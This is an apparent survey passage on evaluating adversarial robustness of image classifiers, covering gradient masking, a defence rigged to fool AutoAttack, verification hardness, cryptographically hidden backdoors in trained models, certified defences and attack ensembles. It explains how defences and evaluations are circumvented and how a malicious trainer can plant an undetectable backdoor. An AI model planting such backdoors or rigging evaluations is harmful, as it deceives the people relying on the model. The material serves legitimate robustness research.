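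One detector that Tramèr and colleagues attacked rests on the idea that adversarial examples tolerate noise less well than ordinary pictures do. Let $y$ be the class that the classifier predicts, $i$ any other class, and $\delta$ random noise. The detector computes how much of the predicted class's lead disappears when it adds noise:

$$\left(z_y(x) - z_i(x)\right) - \mathbb{E}_\delta\left[z_y(x+\delta) - z_i(x+\delta)\right]$$

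It rejects the picture if this drop exceeds a threshold for any class $i$. The table uses invented numbers and a threshold of 2:

| Picture | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Drop | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | Accepts |
| From PGD | 20 | 8 | 12 | Rejects |
| From an attack that seeks the smallest change | 0.1 | −3 | 3.1 | Rejects |

PGD continues to raise the loss after the classifier has made its mistake, which gives the wrong class an abnormally large lead. An attack that seeks the smallest change stops just past the point where the classification changes, so a little noise can change it back. Averaging PGD's gradients over noise increases the wrong class's lead when noise is added, but doesn't keep that lead at a normal level when there is no noise. Tramèr and colleagues found adversarial examples that pass this detector by imitating the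 logits of ordinary pictures. The standard attacks missed these examples because they weren't searching for pictures with ordinary logits.

### When the highest loss is not an adversarial example

Gradient masking prevents an attack from reaching the highest loss. Tramèr and colleagues describe a deeper problem, which is that the loss itself may be inconsistent, so that a higher value doesn't always mean a stronger attack. An attack that uses such a loss can fail even if its optimiser is perfect.

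Their clearest example is a defence with a separate detector for each class. Detector $i$ gives the picture a score $h_i(x)$. The defence chooses the class with the highest score and rejects the picture if even that score is below a threshold. Its developers tested it by maximising the highest score of any wrong class, $\max_{i \neq y} h_i(x)$. Suppose the correct class is "cat", the threshold is 0, and the threat model allows two altered versions of the picture:

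| Picture | Cat | Dog | Ship | Developers' loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 1 | −2 | 1 | Cat |
| Version A | 10 | 7 | 4 | 7 | Cat |
| Version B | 2 | 3 | −2 | 3 | Dog |

Version B is an adversarial example, but version A has the higher loss because all its scores have risen together. A perfect optimiser would therefore return version A, and the evaluator would record the defence as robust on this picture. A better loss is the dog score minus the highest other score, which is −3 for the original and version A and 1 for version B. Tramèr and colleagues used a loss of this kind, targeting each wrong class in turn, and reduced the defence's accuracy from 55% to 37%.

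A loss can also waste effort without being completely misleading. The same developers tested a second version of their defence, in which an ordinary classifier picks the class and only that class's detector checks the picture. Once their attack had fooled the classifier, it maximised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes, although only the detector for the chosen class mattered. The threat model limits the total change to the picture, so any change used on an irrelevant detector is wasted.

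Cross-entropy is inconsistent even for a plain classifier, as Liu and colleagues' example showed, where the failed picture had the higher loss. A classifier is always right when it gives the correct class a probability above 1/2, and always wrong when it gives it less than $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. With ten classes, cross-entropy can therefore mislead only when it is between $\log 2$, about 0.69, and $\log 10$, about 2.30. The DLR loss has no such range, because it is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong, but it too becomes inconsistent if the defence adds a detector. An attack's fixed loss may therefore be consistent for one defence but not for another.

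### A defence built to defeat AutoAttack

Tramèr and colleagues state an informal "no-free-lunch" theorem, which is that for any proposed attack, someone can build a defence that defeats it without being robust. Defeating AutoAttack this way takes only two steps. AutoAttack combines two forms of Auto-PGD with FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that alters the classification, and Square Attack, which changes random square patches and uses only the model's scores.

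The first step is to choose a model on which FAB and Square Attack fail but Auto-PGD succeeds, for example one that keeps 80% accuracy against FAB and Square Attack but only 10% against Auto-PGD. The second step is to add a quantisation layer, which rounds every logit to the nearest multiple of 0.001, so 2.3417 becomes 2.342. Rounding can change the model's prediction only if its two highest logits were almost equal, so the model has practically the same adversarial examples as before.

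The gradient, however, is gone. If $\tilde{z}_i$ is the rounded version of the logit $z_i$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde{z}_i} \cdot \frac{\partial \tilde{z}_i}{\partial z_i} \cdot \nabla_x z_i.$$

The middle factor is the slope of a staircase, which is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it does not exist. The whole gradient is therefore zero for any loss, so changing from cross-entropy to DLR makes no difference. As with very large logits, PGD and Auto-PGD never leave their starting points, and FAB has no gradient to follow. Square Attack receives almost the same scores as before and does about as badly. AutoAttack now reports about 80% accuracy for a model whose robust accuracy is at most about 10%.

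An expert who reads the code will use BPDA to leave out the rounding when computing gradients. Auto-PGD, otherwise unchanged, then brings the accuracy back down to about 10%.

The first step is necessary because rounding alone doesn't stop every attack. If raising one pixel value by 1/255 changes a logit by 0.02, the change spans twenty rounding steps, so an attack can measure it by comparing the scores before and after. Tramèr and colleagues point out that such an estimate would work on an undefended network with finely rounded logits. This is why AutoAttack includes an attack that doesn't use gradients, and why the example needs a model that withstands that attack.

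AutoAttack's developers could add a rule that removes rounding layers, but someone could then write the rounding in a form the rule doesn't recognise. The example proves that a fixed attack can leave a large gap between measured and true robustness, but it doesn't show how often this happens with defences that people seriously propose. Tramèr and colleagues concede that defences built this way are generally not interesting, though the defence with the function $\log(\exp(y))$ came close to being one by accident.

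### Is a universal attack possible in principle?

The one exception to the informal theorem is an attack that tries every permitted picture. It finds any adversarial example that exists, whatever the defence does to its gradients, provided the defence always gives the same answer to the same picture. This attack is universal, but nobody can run it, because a single CIFAR-10 picture has up to about $10^{3780}$ permitted versions.

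A verifier, a program that tries to prove facts about a network, can avoid checking pictures one at a time. Many networks consist of weighted sums and ReLUs, functions that return a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Fixing which case each ReLU is in makes the rest of the network linear and easy to check, but $n$ ReLUs can have up to $2^n$ combinations of cases.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that no method is likely to avoid this difficulty on every network. It studied the problem of deciding whether any input within given linear limits leads to an output within given linear limits. Searching for an adversarial example is a case of this problem, with limits on the pixel values and the condition that a wrong class gets the highest score. The paper proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems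 whose solutions are quick to check.

The proof turns a famous logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the puzzle is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can compute whether a clause with entries $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ holds:

$$y = 1 - \max\left(0,\ 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3)\right)$$

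If all three entries are 0, then $y = 0$. If at least one is 1, then $y = 1$. For "not c", the network uses $1 - c$. A final unit adds up the results for all $n$ clauses, so its output is $n$ only if every clause holds. Finding an input that produces the output $n` therefore means solving the puzzle. A method that always found such an input when one existed, in time polynomial in the size of the network, would also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. That would prove P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

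This does not mean that verification must take exponential time. Researchers long assumed that 3-SAT does, but this assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is false, as Cook explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026). But the algorithm that refuted it doesn't help evaluators. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store.

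NP-completeness also concerns only the worst case. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on 45 networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs. Each network has up to $2^{300}$ on/off combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, but the verifier could ignore many of the ReLUs in practice. It proved several safety properties and, for certain inputs, that small changes would not alter the system's advice. Image classifiers are usually much larger than these networks.

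### Adversarial examples behind a secret key

Cryptography gives a stronger reason to doubt that an efficient universal attack exists. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest company could return a classifier with a backdoor and keep a secret key. With the key, it can get the classifier to approve any application by changing the application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount.

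One of their constructions uses digital signatures. In a signature scheme, the holder of a secret key can sign messages, anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures, and nobody else can feasibly forge one. The company adds a check to the classifier that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. For ordinary inputs the check fails, and the classifier works normally. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives whatever answer the company has chosen. An attacker who reads the entire program, including the check, still can't feasibly produce an input that passes.

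Suppose the company adds this backdoor to a perfectly accurate classifier with no adversarial examples. Every input now has an adversarial example, so the classifier's robust accuracy falls from 100% to 0%. But if we measure it using any efficient attack without the key, we still get about 100%, even if we adapt the attack to the defence.

The construction needs only the basic cryptographic assumption that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse). Someone who can only query the classifier cannot detect the backdoor, but someone who has the code might notice the signature check and suspect a backdoor, even without being able to exploit it.

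Goldwasser and colleagues also hide backdoors from observers who can see all the weights and the training data. These methods work only for networks with one hidden layer. The company training the network follows the prescribed algorithm and tampers only with its random numbers. One version depends on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and the other on the difficulty of sparse PCA (finding a faint sparse pattern in random data).

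An undetectable backdoor does not by itself make adversarial examples hard to find without the key. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that the 2022 paper did not analyse whether someone without the key could find examples as good as the backdoor's. It adds that in the lattice version, an efficient attacker without the key can do better than the backdoor. Undetectability would make adversarial examples hard to find if honest training always produced a classifier that had none, because finding one would then expose the backdoor.

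Bogdanov and colleagues prove such a hardness result for a class of deep networks, again under cryptographic assumptions. But their adversarial examples are pairs of very different inputs that lead to almost the same output, which is the reverse of the usual kind. The networks also have to begin with a fixed random layer that compresses the input. Within this class, even honestly trained networks contain such pairs, and no efficient algorithm can find them. The result doesn't settle whether anything similar holds for the small changes that Auto-PGD looks for.

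These results have little to do with the failures of ordinary defences. The signature construction requires a malicious trainer with a key, and someone who publishes a filter or a detector normally has neither the motive nor the key. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences in their study with techniques already in the literature, so the adversarial examples weren't hard to find for someone who chose the right attack. The cryptographic results do show that the failure of an efficient attack, fixed or adapted, doesn't prove a model is robust.

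### Guarantees that need no attack

A certified defence provides a proof that no permitted change alters the classification of a particular picture. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) contrasts this kind of claim with robust accuracy measured under an attack. A single counterexample would refute a certificate, but a robust accuracy of 60% already allows for failures, so one more adversarial example does not refute it.

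Interval bound propagation produces such proofs by tracking ranges of values through the network. Suppose an input $a$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and an input $b$ lies between 0.1 and 0.3. A unit that computes $a - b$ must then output a value between 0.1 and 0.5. If that output is the correct class's lead over its only rival, the lead is always positive and the proof is complete.

The ranges are often too wide. Suppose two units both equal $a$, and the correct class leads by the first unit minus the second, plus 0.1. The lead is always exactly 0.1, so there is no adversarial example. But the method treats the two units as independent and obtains a range from −0.1 to 0.3, so it issues no certificate. Developers of certified defences therefore train their networks to keep these ranges narrow.

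Randomised smoothing works with larger networks. It adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the picture and returns the most frequent answer. If this answer has a probability of at least $p$, with $p$ above 1/2, then no change of length less than

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter it. Length here means the $L_2$ norm, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius $r$ is about 0.58. Since one has to estimate $p$ from a sample, the certificate holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

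Goldwasser and colleagues recommend a similar averaging against their own backdoors, because it limits the effect of small changes to the input however the model was trained. It works only if the noise is large enough relative to the changes the backdoor uses, but more noise makes the classifier less accurate.

Certified accuracy is the share of pictures with a correct, proven answer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports it alongside accuracy under AutoAttack, which can never be lower than certified accuracy. The smoothing method in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) classifies 85.4% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but certifies only 44.3% at a radius of 0.75 and at most 12.5% at a radius of 2. A change of length 0.75, spread evenly over all 3,072 values in a picture,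 alters each by only about 3.5 out of 255.

Attacks can still expose a mistake in a certified defence's proof or its implementation, and they can show that a picture without a certificate really has an adversarial example. Most of the filters, detectors and training methods that evaluators encounter have no certificate, so an attack is the only available test for them.

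## How much does combining different attacks gain?

An evaluator who doesn't know which attack works against a defence can run several that rest on different assumptions. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack runs a fixed set of four. The gain from combining them depends on how often one attack succeeds where the others fail.

### Scoring by the worst case

AutoAttack counts a picture as broken if any of its members finds an adversarial example. Suppose an evaluator runs two attacks on five pictures:

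| Picture | First attack | Second attack | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Succeeds | Fails | Broken |
| 2 | Succeeds | Fails | Broken |
| 3 | Succeeds | Succeeds | Broken |
| 4 | Fails | Succeeds | Broken |
| 5 | Fails | Fails | Robust |

The first attack alone leaves a robust accuracy of 40%, and the second alone leaves 60%. Together they leave 20%, because only picture 5 withstands both. If the second attack had succeeded on pictures 2 and 3 instead, the combined figure would have stayed at 40%. So a weak attack can be worth adding if it breaks pictures that the stronger one misses.

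The combined figure is still an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. Adding an attack can lower the combined figure but never raise it, so the only drawback is the extra computing time.

### The four members

These are AutoAttack's members and what each may spend on one picture:

| Member | Information it uses | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Gradient of the loss | 1 run of 100 iterations |
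| Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss | Gradient of the loss | 9 runs of 100 iterations, one for each target class |
| FAB, targeted | Gradients of the logits | 9 runs of 100 iterations, one for each target class |
| Square Attack | Scores only | 1 run of up to 5,000 queries |

The attacks run in this order, and each receives only the pictures that the earlier ones failed to break.

FAB stands for Fast Adaptive Boundary, where "adaptive" again describes the search, not any knowledge of the defence. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduced it. FAB looks for the boundary between two classes and then follows it back towards the original picture, whereas PGD uses the full change it is allowed to make to the picture to raise a loss.

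Suppose the original picture is (100, 50) and the search has reached (104, 42). The correct class leads the target class by 6 there. According to the gradients, the lead falls by 2 for each unit added to the first value and by 1 for each unit added to the second. If these rates held everywhere, the lead would be zero along a straight line. FAB calculates two points on that line:

- The point nearest to the current picture is (106, 44).
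- The point nearest to the original is (102, 52).

The next picture is a weighted average of the two. With a weight of 0.1 on the second point, it is (105.6, 44.8). If the classifier gets this picture wrong, FAB moves a tenth of the way back to the original, to (105.04, 45.32), and repeats the calculation from there. (The real algorithm also steps slightly past the line, which makes a misclassification more likely.)

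FAB needs no step size, because the distance to the line determines how far it moves. Under the $L_\infty$ norm, this distance is

$$\frac{|z_t - z_y|}{\lVert \nabla_x z_t - \nabla_x z_y \rVert_1},$$

where $y$ is the correct class and $t$ the target. In the example it is 6/(2 + 1) = 2. Multiplying all the logits by 100 gives 600/300, which is still 2, so very large logits don't stop FAB as they stop an attack on the cross-entropy loss. On the CIFAR-10 model with vanishing gradients, FAB left an accuracy of 40.73%, compared with 79.67% for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. But FAB still relies on gradients, and it fails when they are misleading.

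Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses no gradients. It relies on random search, which tries a random change and keeps it only if the result improves. Under the $L_\infty$ norm, it starts by covering the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, it randomly raises or lowers each of the red, green and blue values by the full amount allowed. Andriushchenko and colleagues had noticed that convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, are particularly sensitive to such stripes.

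The attack then repeats four steps until it finds an adversarial example or runs out of queries:

1. It picks a square at a random position in the picture.
2. For each of the three colours, it randomly chooses up or down and moves every value in the square to that end of its allowed range. With a limit of 8, a value that was originally 100 becomes 92 or 108.
3. It asks the classifier for its scores on the new picture.
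4. It keeps the change if the correct class's lead over its strongest rival has shrunk, and otherwise discards it.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, much as the step size falls in Auto-PGD. In AutoAttack they start at 80% of the image, or 29 × 29 pixels of a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image. This share halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 queries, so the last squares are 4 × 4 pixels. The full schedule covers 10,000 queries and has two more halvings, but AutoAttack stops at 5,000 queries.

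### The version for randomised defences

Croce and Hein prepared a different version for defences that make random choices. In it, Auto-PGD averages gradients and uses untargeted losses, and Square Attack averages the loss over 20 queries before accepting a change. Square Attack runs for only 1,000 iterations because each one takes more computation. They left out FAB because it returns pictures on or very near the boundary between two classes, where a slightly different random draw can undo the mistake.

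Croce and Hein also changed the scoring by keeping, for each picture, the adversarial example that fooled the defence most often in five attempts, so one lucky draw didn't count as a success. In all nine evaluations of six models, the measured accuracy was lower than the published one, by more than 10 points in seven of them. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels, had a published accuracy of 52.8% when used with adversarial training. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy lowered this to 30.1%, and the combination of attacks lowered it to 26.3%.

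Since the evaluator has to recognise that a defence is random and choose the right version, even AutoAttack requires a little adaptation.

### The test of 2020

Croce and Hein ran the standard version of AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. It reduced accuracy below the published figure on 48 of them, by more than 10 points on 13 models and more than 30 points on eight. On the remaining model, AutoAttack left an accuracy of 52.84%, compared with the published 52.81%. That model's developers had used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each, or 36,000 steps per picture, while AutoAttack's three gradient-based attacks take a combined 1,900 steps at most.

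These comparisons are with the developers' own tests, so they reflect how weak those tests were as well as how strong AutoAttack is. The results for individual members are more useful for judging what the combination adds. The last column gives the accuracy that the developers had published:

| Defence | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
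| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 89.62% |
| Jacobian regularisation, CIFAR-10 | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, CIFAR-10 | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

The k-Winners-Take-All model classifies 79.28% of unaltered pictures correctly, and FAB did not lower that figure. The defence's gradients are valid only over tiny distances. Square Attack does not use them, and it made the model misclassify most of the pictures. Against Jacobian regularisation, however, Square Attack did badly, while both forms of Auto-PGD reduced the accuracy almost to zero.

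Croce and Hein also reported the largest gap between the accuracy each member left and the accuracy the best member left on the same model. The gap was under 12 percentage points for Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, 59 for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. Square Attack's gap was larger on one model in their appendix, where it left an accuracy of 88.55% and targeted Auto-PGD left 0.01%.

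An evaluator who could run only one of the four attacks should therefore choose targeted Auto-PGD. On 38 of the 49 models, adding the other three lowered its result by less than one percentage point. The remaining 11 include six of the nine MNIST models, where Square Attack was the strongest attack, and k-Winners-Take-All, where the difference was almost 14 points.

The gain is even smaller against whichever single attack did best on each model, which the full set never beat by more than 2.2 points. AutoAttack's benefit in these tests came mostly from not having to guess the best attack in advance, and much less from its attacks succeeding on different images.

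The result also depends on the fixed budget each attack is given. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts against k-Winners-Take-All, it reduced the defence's accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 pictures. All four attacks together had reduced it only to 18.50% with their normal budgets.

### Ensembles built by search

Croce and Hein selected AutoAttack's members by hand. In *Composite Adversarial Attacks*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020) instead selected attacks with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates so far. Their attacks run in a chain, each starting from the picture the previous one produced. Between attacks, a correction brings the total change back within the limit.

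For $L_\infty$ attacks, the algorithm could choose from six attacks, their order, their number of iterations and the size of the change each may make. It rewarded a high success rate and a low number of gradient computations. Searching on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model produced a chain of three attacks. The first two push the picture towards several target classes, and the third uses Carlini and Wagner's loss. Mao and colleagues then applied this chain unchanged to other defences:

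| CIFAR-10 defence | AutoAttack | Best single attack in the pool | Best ensemble from the pool | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 49.25% | 50.12% | 49.58% | 49.18% |
| TRADES | 51.28% | 52.01% | 51.51% | 51.19% |
| MMA | 41.44% | 41.85% | 41.56% | 40.87% |
| Semi-Adv | 59.53% | 60.74% | 60.12% | 59.45% |

The chain beat AutoAttack by 0.07 to 0.68 points on all seven CIFAR-10 defences tested, using about a sixth as many gradient computations. It also beat the best ensemble of separate attacks from the same pool, so starting one attack where another ended seems to help. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) puts the improvement over AutoAttack at up to 1%, which fits the CIFAR-10 results. On two ImageNet models under the $L_\infty$ norm, however, the chain gained about two points.

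Most of these defences, like the model used for the search, use some form of adversarial training. Mao and colleagues say that a chain found on one defence is not guaranteed to work on another. A new search for each defence lowered accuracy by a further 0.1 points on average.

AutoAE, which Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, introduced, keeps the attacks separate and scores them by the worst case. It begins with an empty ensemble $E$ and considers every attack $a$ with every permitted number of iterations $t$. If $Q(E)$ is the share of training pictures that the ensemble breaks, AutoAE adds the pair with the highest value of

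$$\frac{Q(E + (a, t)) - Q(E)}{t}.$$

At each step, AutoAE picks the attack that breaks the most additional pictures per iteration. Suppose there are 100 pictures, and attack A breaks 40 of them in 32 iterations, B breaks 50 in 63, and C breaks 35 in 125. AutoAE starts with A, which breaks 1.25 pictures per iteration. Suppose A has already broken 38 of B's 50 pictures and 15 of C's 35. B would then add 12 pictures, or 0.19 per iteration, and C would add 20, or 0.16 per iteration. AutoAE picks B next, although C would break more new pictures. It stops when no attack adds anything or when the next one would take the total above 1,000 iterations.

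This greedy rule guarantees that the finished ensemble reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best success rate that any ensemble from the same pool could reach in the same number of iterations. The proof uses diminishing returns, since the number of extra pictures an attack would add can only shrink or stay the same as other attacks join the ensemble. But the guarantee holds only for the model and pictures used to build the ensemble, so it doesn't carry over to a new defence.

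Liu, Peng and Tang tested that case. They built one ensemble for each of two norms, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures and two older models that ranked only 49th and 14th on the RobustBench leaderboards for their norms. They then ran these AutoAE ensembles unchanged on 45 of the leaderboards' top defences. The ensembles did at least as well as AutoAttack and the chained attacks on 44 of the defences, and on 29 they found a lower accuracy than any previously recorded.

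The improvements were mostly tiny. On 39 of the 45 defences, AutoAE's result was less than 0.2 points below AutoAttack's. The largest difference was 3.3 points, on a model for the $L_2$ norm, although 11 of the 15 models in that group showed no difference. These results suggest that combining similar attacks gains little over AutoAttack on the leading defences. Liu, Peng and Tang left Square Attack out of the pool and included only attacks that rely on gradients, so AutoAE would be a poor choice against a defence like k-Winners-Take-All.

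### Changing the loss during a run

Combining attacks usually means spending more iterations, which makes it hard to separate the benefit of variety from that of extra computation. Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022), kept the total at 100 iterations. They used ordinary PGD with a fixed step size and tried different ways of dividing the iterations between two losses. These are the average accuracies over 15 CIFAR-10 models:

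| Use of the 100 iterations | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All with cross-entropy | 58.47% |
| All with Carlini and Wagner's loss | 56.95% |
| Two separate runs of 50, one with each loss, scored by the worst case | 56.08% |
| 50 with cross-entropy, then 50 more from the same point with Carlini and Wagner's loss | 55.80% |

Two short runs with different losses did better than one long run with either loss on all 15 models. Starting the second run from the first run's last image, instead of starting over, gained another 0.28 points on average and helped on every model. A weighted sum of the two losses did worse than either two-run method.

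Both the order and the choice of losses matter. Cross-entropy works better first, as Al-Najjar and Jelasity later found for their hybrid. Switching from Carlini and Wagner's loss to DLR brought almost no improvement because the two are so similar. Mao and colleagues likewise noticed that pairing two whole attacks that share a principle and a loss always added little.

The strongest variant on average uses cross-entropy, Carlini and Wagner's loss and DLR for about a third of the run each. At 100 iterations, it beat the untargeted versions of AutoAttack's three gradient-based attacks on all 15 models, although it had neither momentum nor an automatic step size. Five of the models also appear in Croce and Hein's 2020 test, where the full AutoAttack used about 19 times as many gradient steps and left accuracies only 0.3 to 1.0 points lower. Antoniou and colleagues took all their models from RobustBench,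 and all had some robustness already, so the test doesn't cover defences that mask their gradients on purpose.

### What each part of AutoAttack adds

Melis, Scionis and colleagues, in *Less Is More?* (2025), took AutoAttack apart to see whether all four members are worth their cost. They ran it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and recorded the success rate after each member. The number of queries counts every classification and every gradient computation. These are their results for two of the four models, under the $L_\infty$ norm and without random starting points or gradient averaging:

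| Members run so far | Adversarially trained network: success rate | Queries per picture | k-Winners-Take-All: success rate | Queries per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 28.6% | 196 | 64.3% | 142 |
| + Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 32.2% | 1,440 | 75.6% | 629 |
| + FAB | 32.2% | 3,290 | 75.6% | 1,267 |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 6,683 | 86.5% | 1,818 |

On the adversarially trained network, FAB and Square Attack used more than three quarters of the queries and broke no further pictures. Results were similar on the two other adversarially trained models. Neither attack added more than one picture in a thousand on these three models in any configuration that Melis and colleagues tried. On k-Winners-Take-All, Square Attack raised the success rate by about ten percentage points, but FAB added nothing.

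Melis and colleagues recommend running only the two forms of Auto-PGD on ordinary robust models, and keeping the full set of attacks for cases where the evaluator suspects gradient masking. This saves a lot of time, but it relies on the evaluator suspecting gradient masking when it is present. It also may not suit other datasets. In the 2020 test, one adversarially trained MNIST model had an accuracy of 93.56% under targeted Auto-PGD and 88.00% under Square Attack. Following the recommendation would have overstated that model's robustness by more than five percentage points.

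FAB is the hardest attack to justify including in the ensemble. In 2020, it was the strongest member on a handful of CIFAR-10 models, beating targeted Auto-PGD by up to 2.4 points. On newer models, it finds almost no adversarial examples that the other attacks miss, yet it adds roughly as many gradient steps as targeted Auto-PGD.

### A minimal test

The evidence supports Croce and Hein's modest claim that AutoAttack should be the minimal test for every new defence. If a model's accuracy is low under AutoAttack, its defence is weak, and anyone can confirm this by checking the adversarial examples. In 2020, the developers of 13 models would have learned by running AutoAttack that their accuracy figures were at least ten points too high, without designing a new attack.

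A high accuracy proves much less. The small gains from AutoAE and the chained attacks show that rearranging known attacks finds little more on adversarially trained networks, since those searches drew on similar attacks and concentrated on such networks. They don't establish that AutoAttack is close to the true value, because a new kind of attack might find more. An ensemble fails on any picture where all its members fail, and none of AutoAttack's members is designed to get past a detector or to replace a non-differentiable part of a defence.

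Developers can also fit their defences to a fixed test, even unintentionally. Mao and colleagues examined the top two defences from a contest in which attackers could change pictures of birds and bicycles without a strict size limit. Both kept nearly 100% accuracy against the contest's standard attacks, which included fog and other distortions, rotations and a gradient-free attack. Chaining the same attacks reduced accuracy to around zero. Part of the drop may come from the larger total change, since this threat model lets the changes add up. Mao and colleagues still conclude that the defences had overfitted to single attacks.

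AutoAttack has become the usual starting point. According to Antoniou and colleagues, the custom as of 2022 was for developers to run AutoAttack first and then, optionally, add adaptive attacks aimed at their own model's weaknesses. By 2025, Melis and colleagues were calling AutoAttack the most used evaluation framework. Researchers also report AutoAttack results alongside certified accuracy, as in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, which together give an upper and a lower limit on the true robust accuracy.

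## Which defences does AutoAttack misjudge, and by how much?

When Tramèr and colleagues submitted their paper on adaptive attacks in 2020, two reviewers offered AutoAttack as a counterexample to the paper's claim that such attacks are necessary. Tramèr and colleagues replied that AutoAttack's results supported the claim. AutoAttack had reduced the accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All to 19%, while their own attack had reduced it to 0%. Their attacks had also done better on ME-Net, Asymmetrical Adversarial Training and a set of generative classifiers.

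They added that AutoAttack didn't directly fit many of the thirteen defences they had studied. Five were detectors, and most of the effort in attacking a detector goes into finding a suitable loss. Another defence protected a speech-to-text model, and another was meant to resist changes to only a few pixels, a threat model that AutoAttack doesn't cover. Most of the defences on which Croce and Hein had tested AutoAttack used adversarial training. This method trains the network on adversarial examples but leaves the way it classifies a picture unchanged, so an evaluator usually has nothing to adapt the attack to.

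Later studies ran both AutoAttack and adapted attacks on the same defence, so we can measure AutoAttack's error. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

### Defences that optimise while they classify

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) examined nine defences that respond to each incoming picture by iteratively adjusting either the picture or the network.

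One of them, SODEF, adds a layer to a robust network. The layer's output solves a differential equation whose solutions should damp small disturbances. SODEF's developers tested it partly by running AutoAttack on the original network and passing the resulting pictures to it. When Croce and colleagues repeated this test, SODEF kept 60.9% accuracy, compared with the original network's 53.9%. But AutoAttack returns the unaltered picture when it finds no adversarial example, so the 53.9% of pictures on which it had failed reached SODEF without any attack. Croce and colleagues then used Auto-PGD with three losses and passed on the altered pictures whether or not they had fooled the original network. SODEF's accuracy fell to 52.2%, slightly below the original network's.

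The same default setting distorted the test of a second defence, which adjusts each picture in 40 steps with the help of an auxiliary network. These are the results of three attacks:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack on the original network, pictures passed to the defence | 67.0% |
| Auto-PGD on the original network, including failed attempts | 63.9% |
| Auto-PGD on the full defence, with BPDA and EOT | 58.4% |

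Roughly three points of the error therefore came from the unaltered pictures, and the other five or six came from attacking the wrong model. The original network had an accuracy of 59.4% without the defence.

Several of the nine defences fell much further, one from 51.02% to 3.7% and another from 65.07% to 12.6%. But the developers of the first had relied on a one-step attack, so its drop is little evidence about AutoAttack. Four of the defences made an already robust network less robust, while making classification 2 to 407 times slower.

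Eight of the nine new evaluations still used Auto-PGD. Croce and colleagues mostly changed how it computed gradients or which model it attacked, and for one defence they list it with nothing added. Much of the error in these cases came from how evaluators had set up the attack for each defence, and Auto-PGD worked well once they set it up correctly.

### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model is a generative network that learns to remove noise from pictures in many small steps. DiffPure, a prominent defence that uses such a model, adds random noise to an incoming picture, removes the noise with the model, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The added noise is meant to drown out the attacker's changes.

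Computing a gradient through every denoising step takes a lot of memory. DiffPure's developers used the adjoint method, which saves memory but depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead computed gradients through a shortened process with fewer denoising steps. Under PGD with EOT, DiffPure kept 74.38% accuracy with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with gradients from the shortened process.

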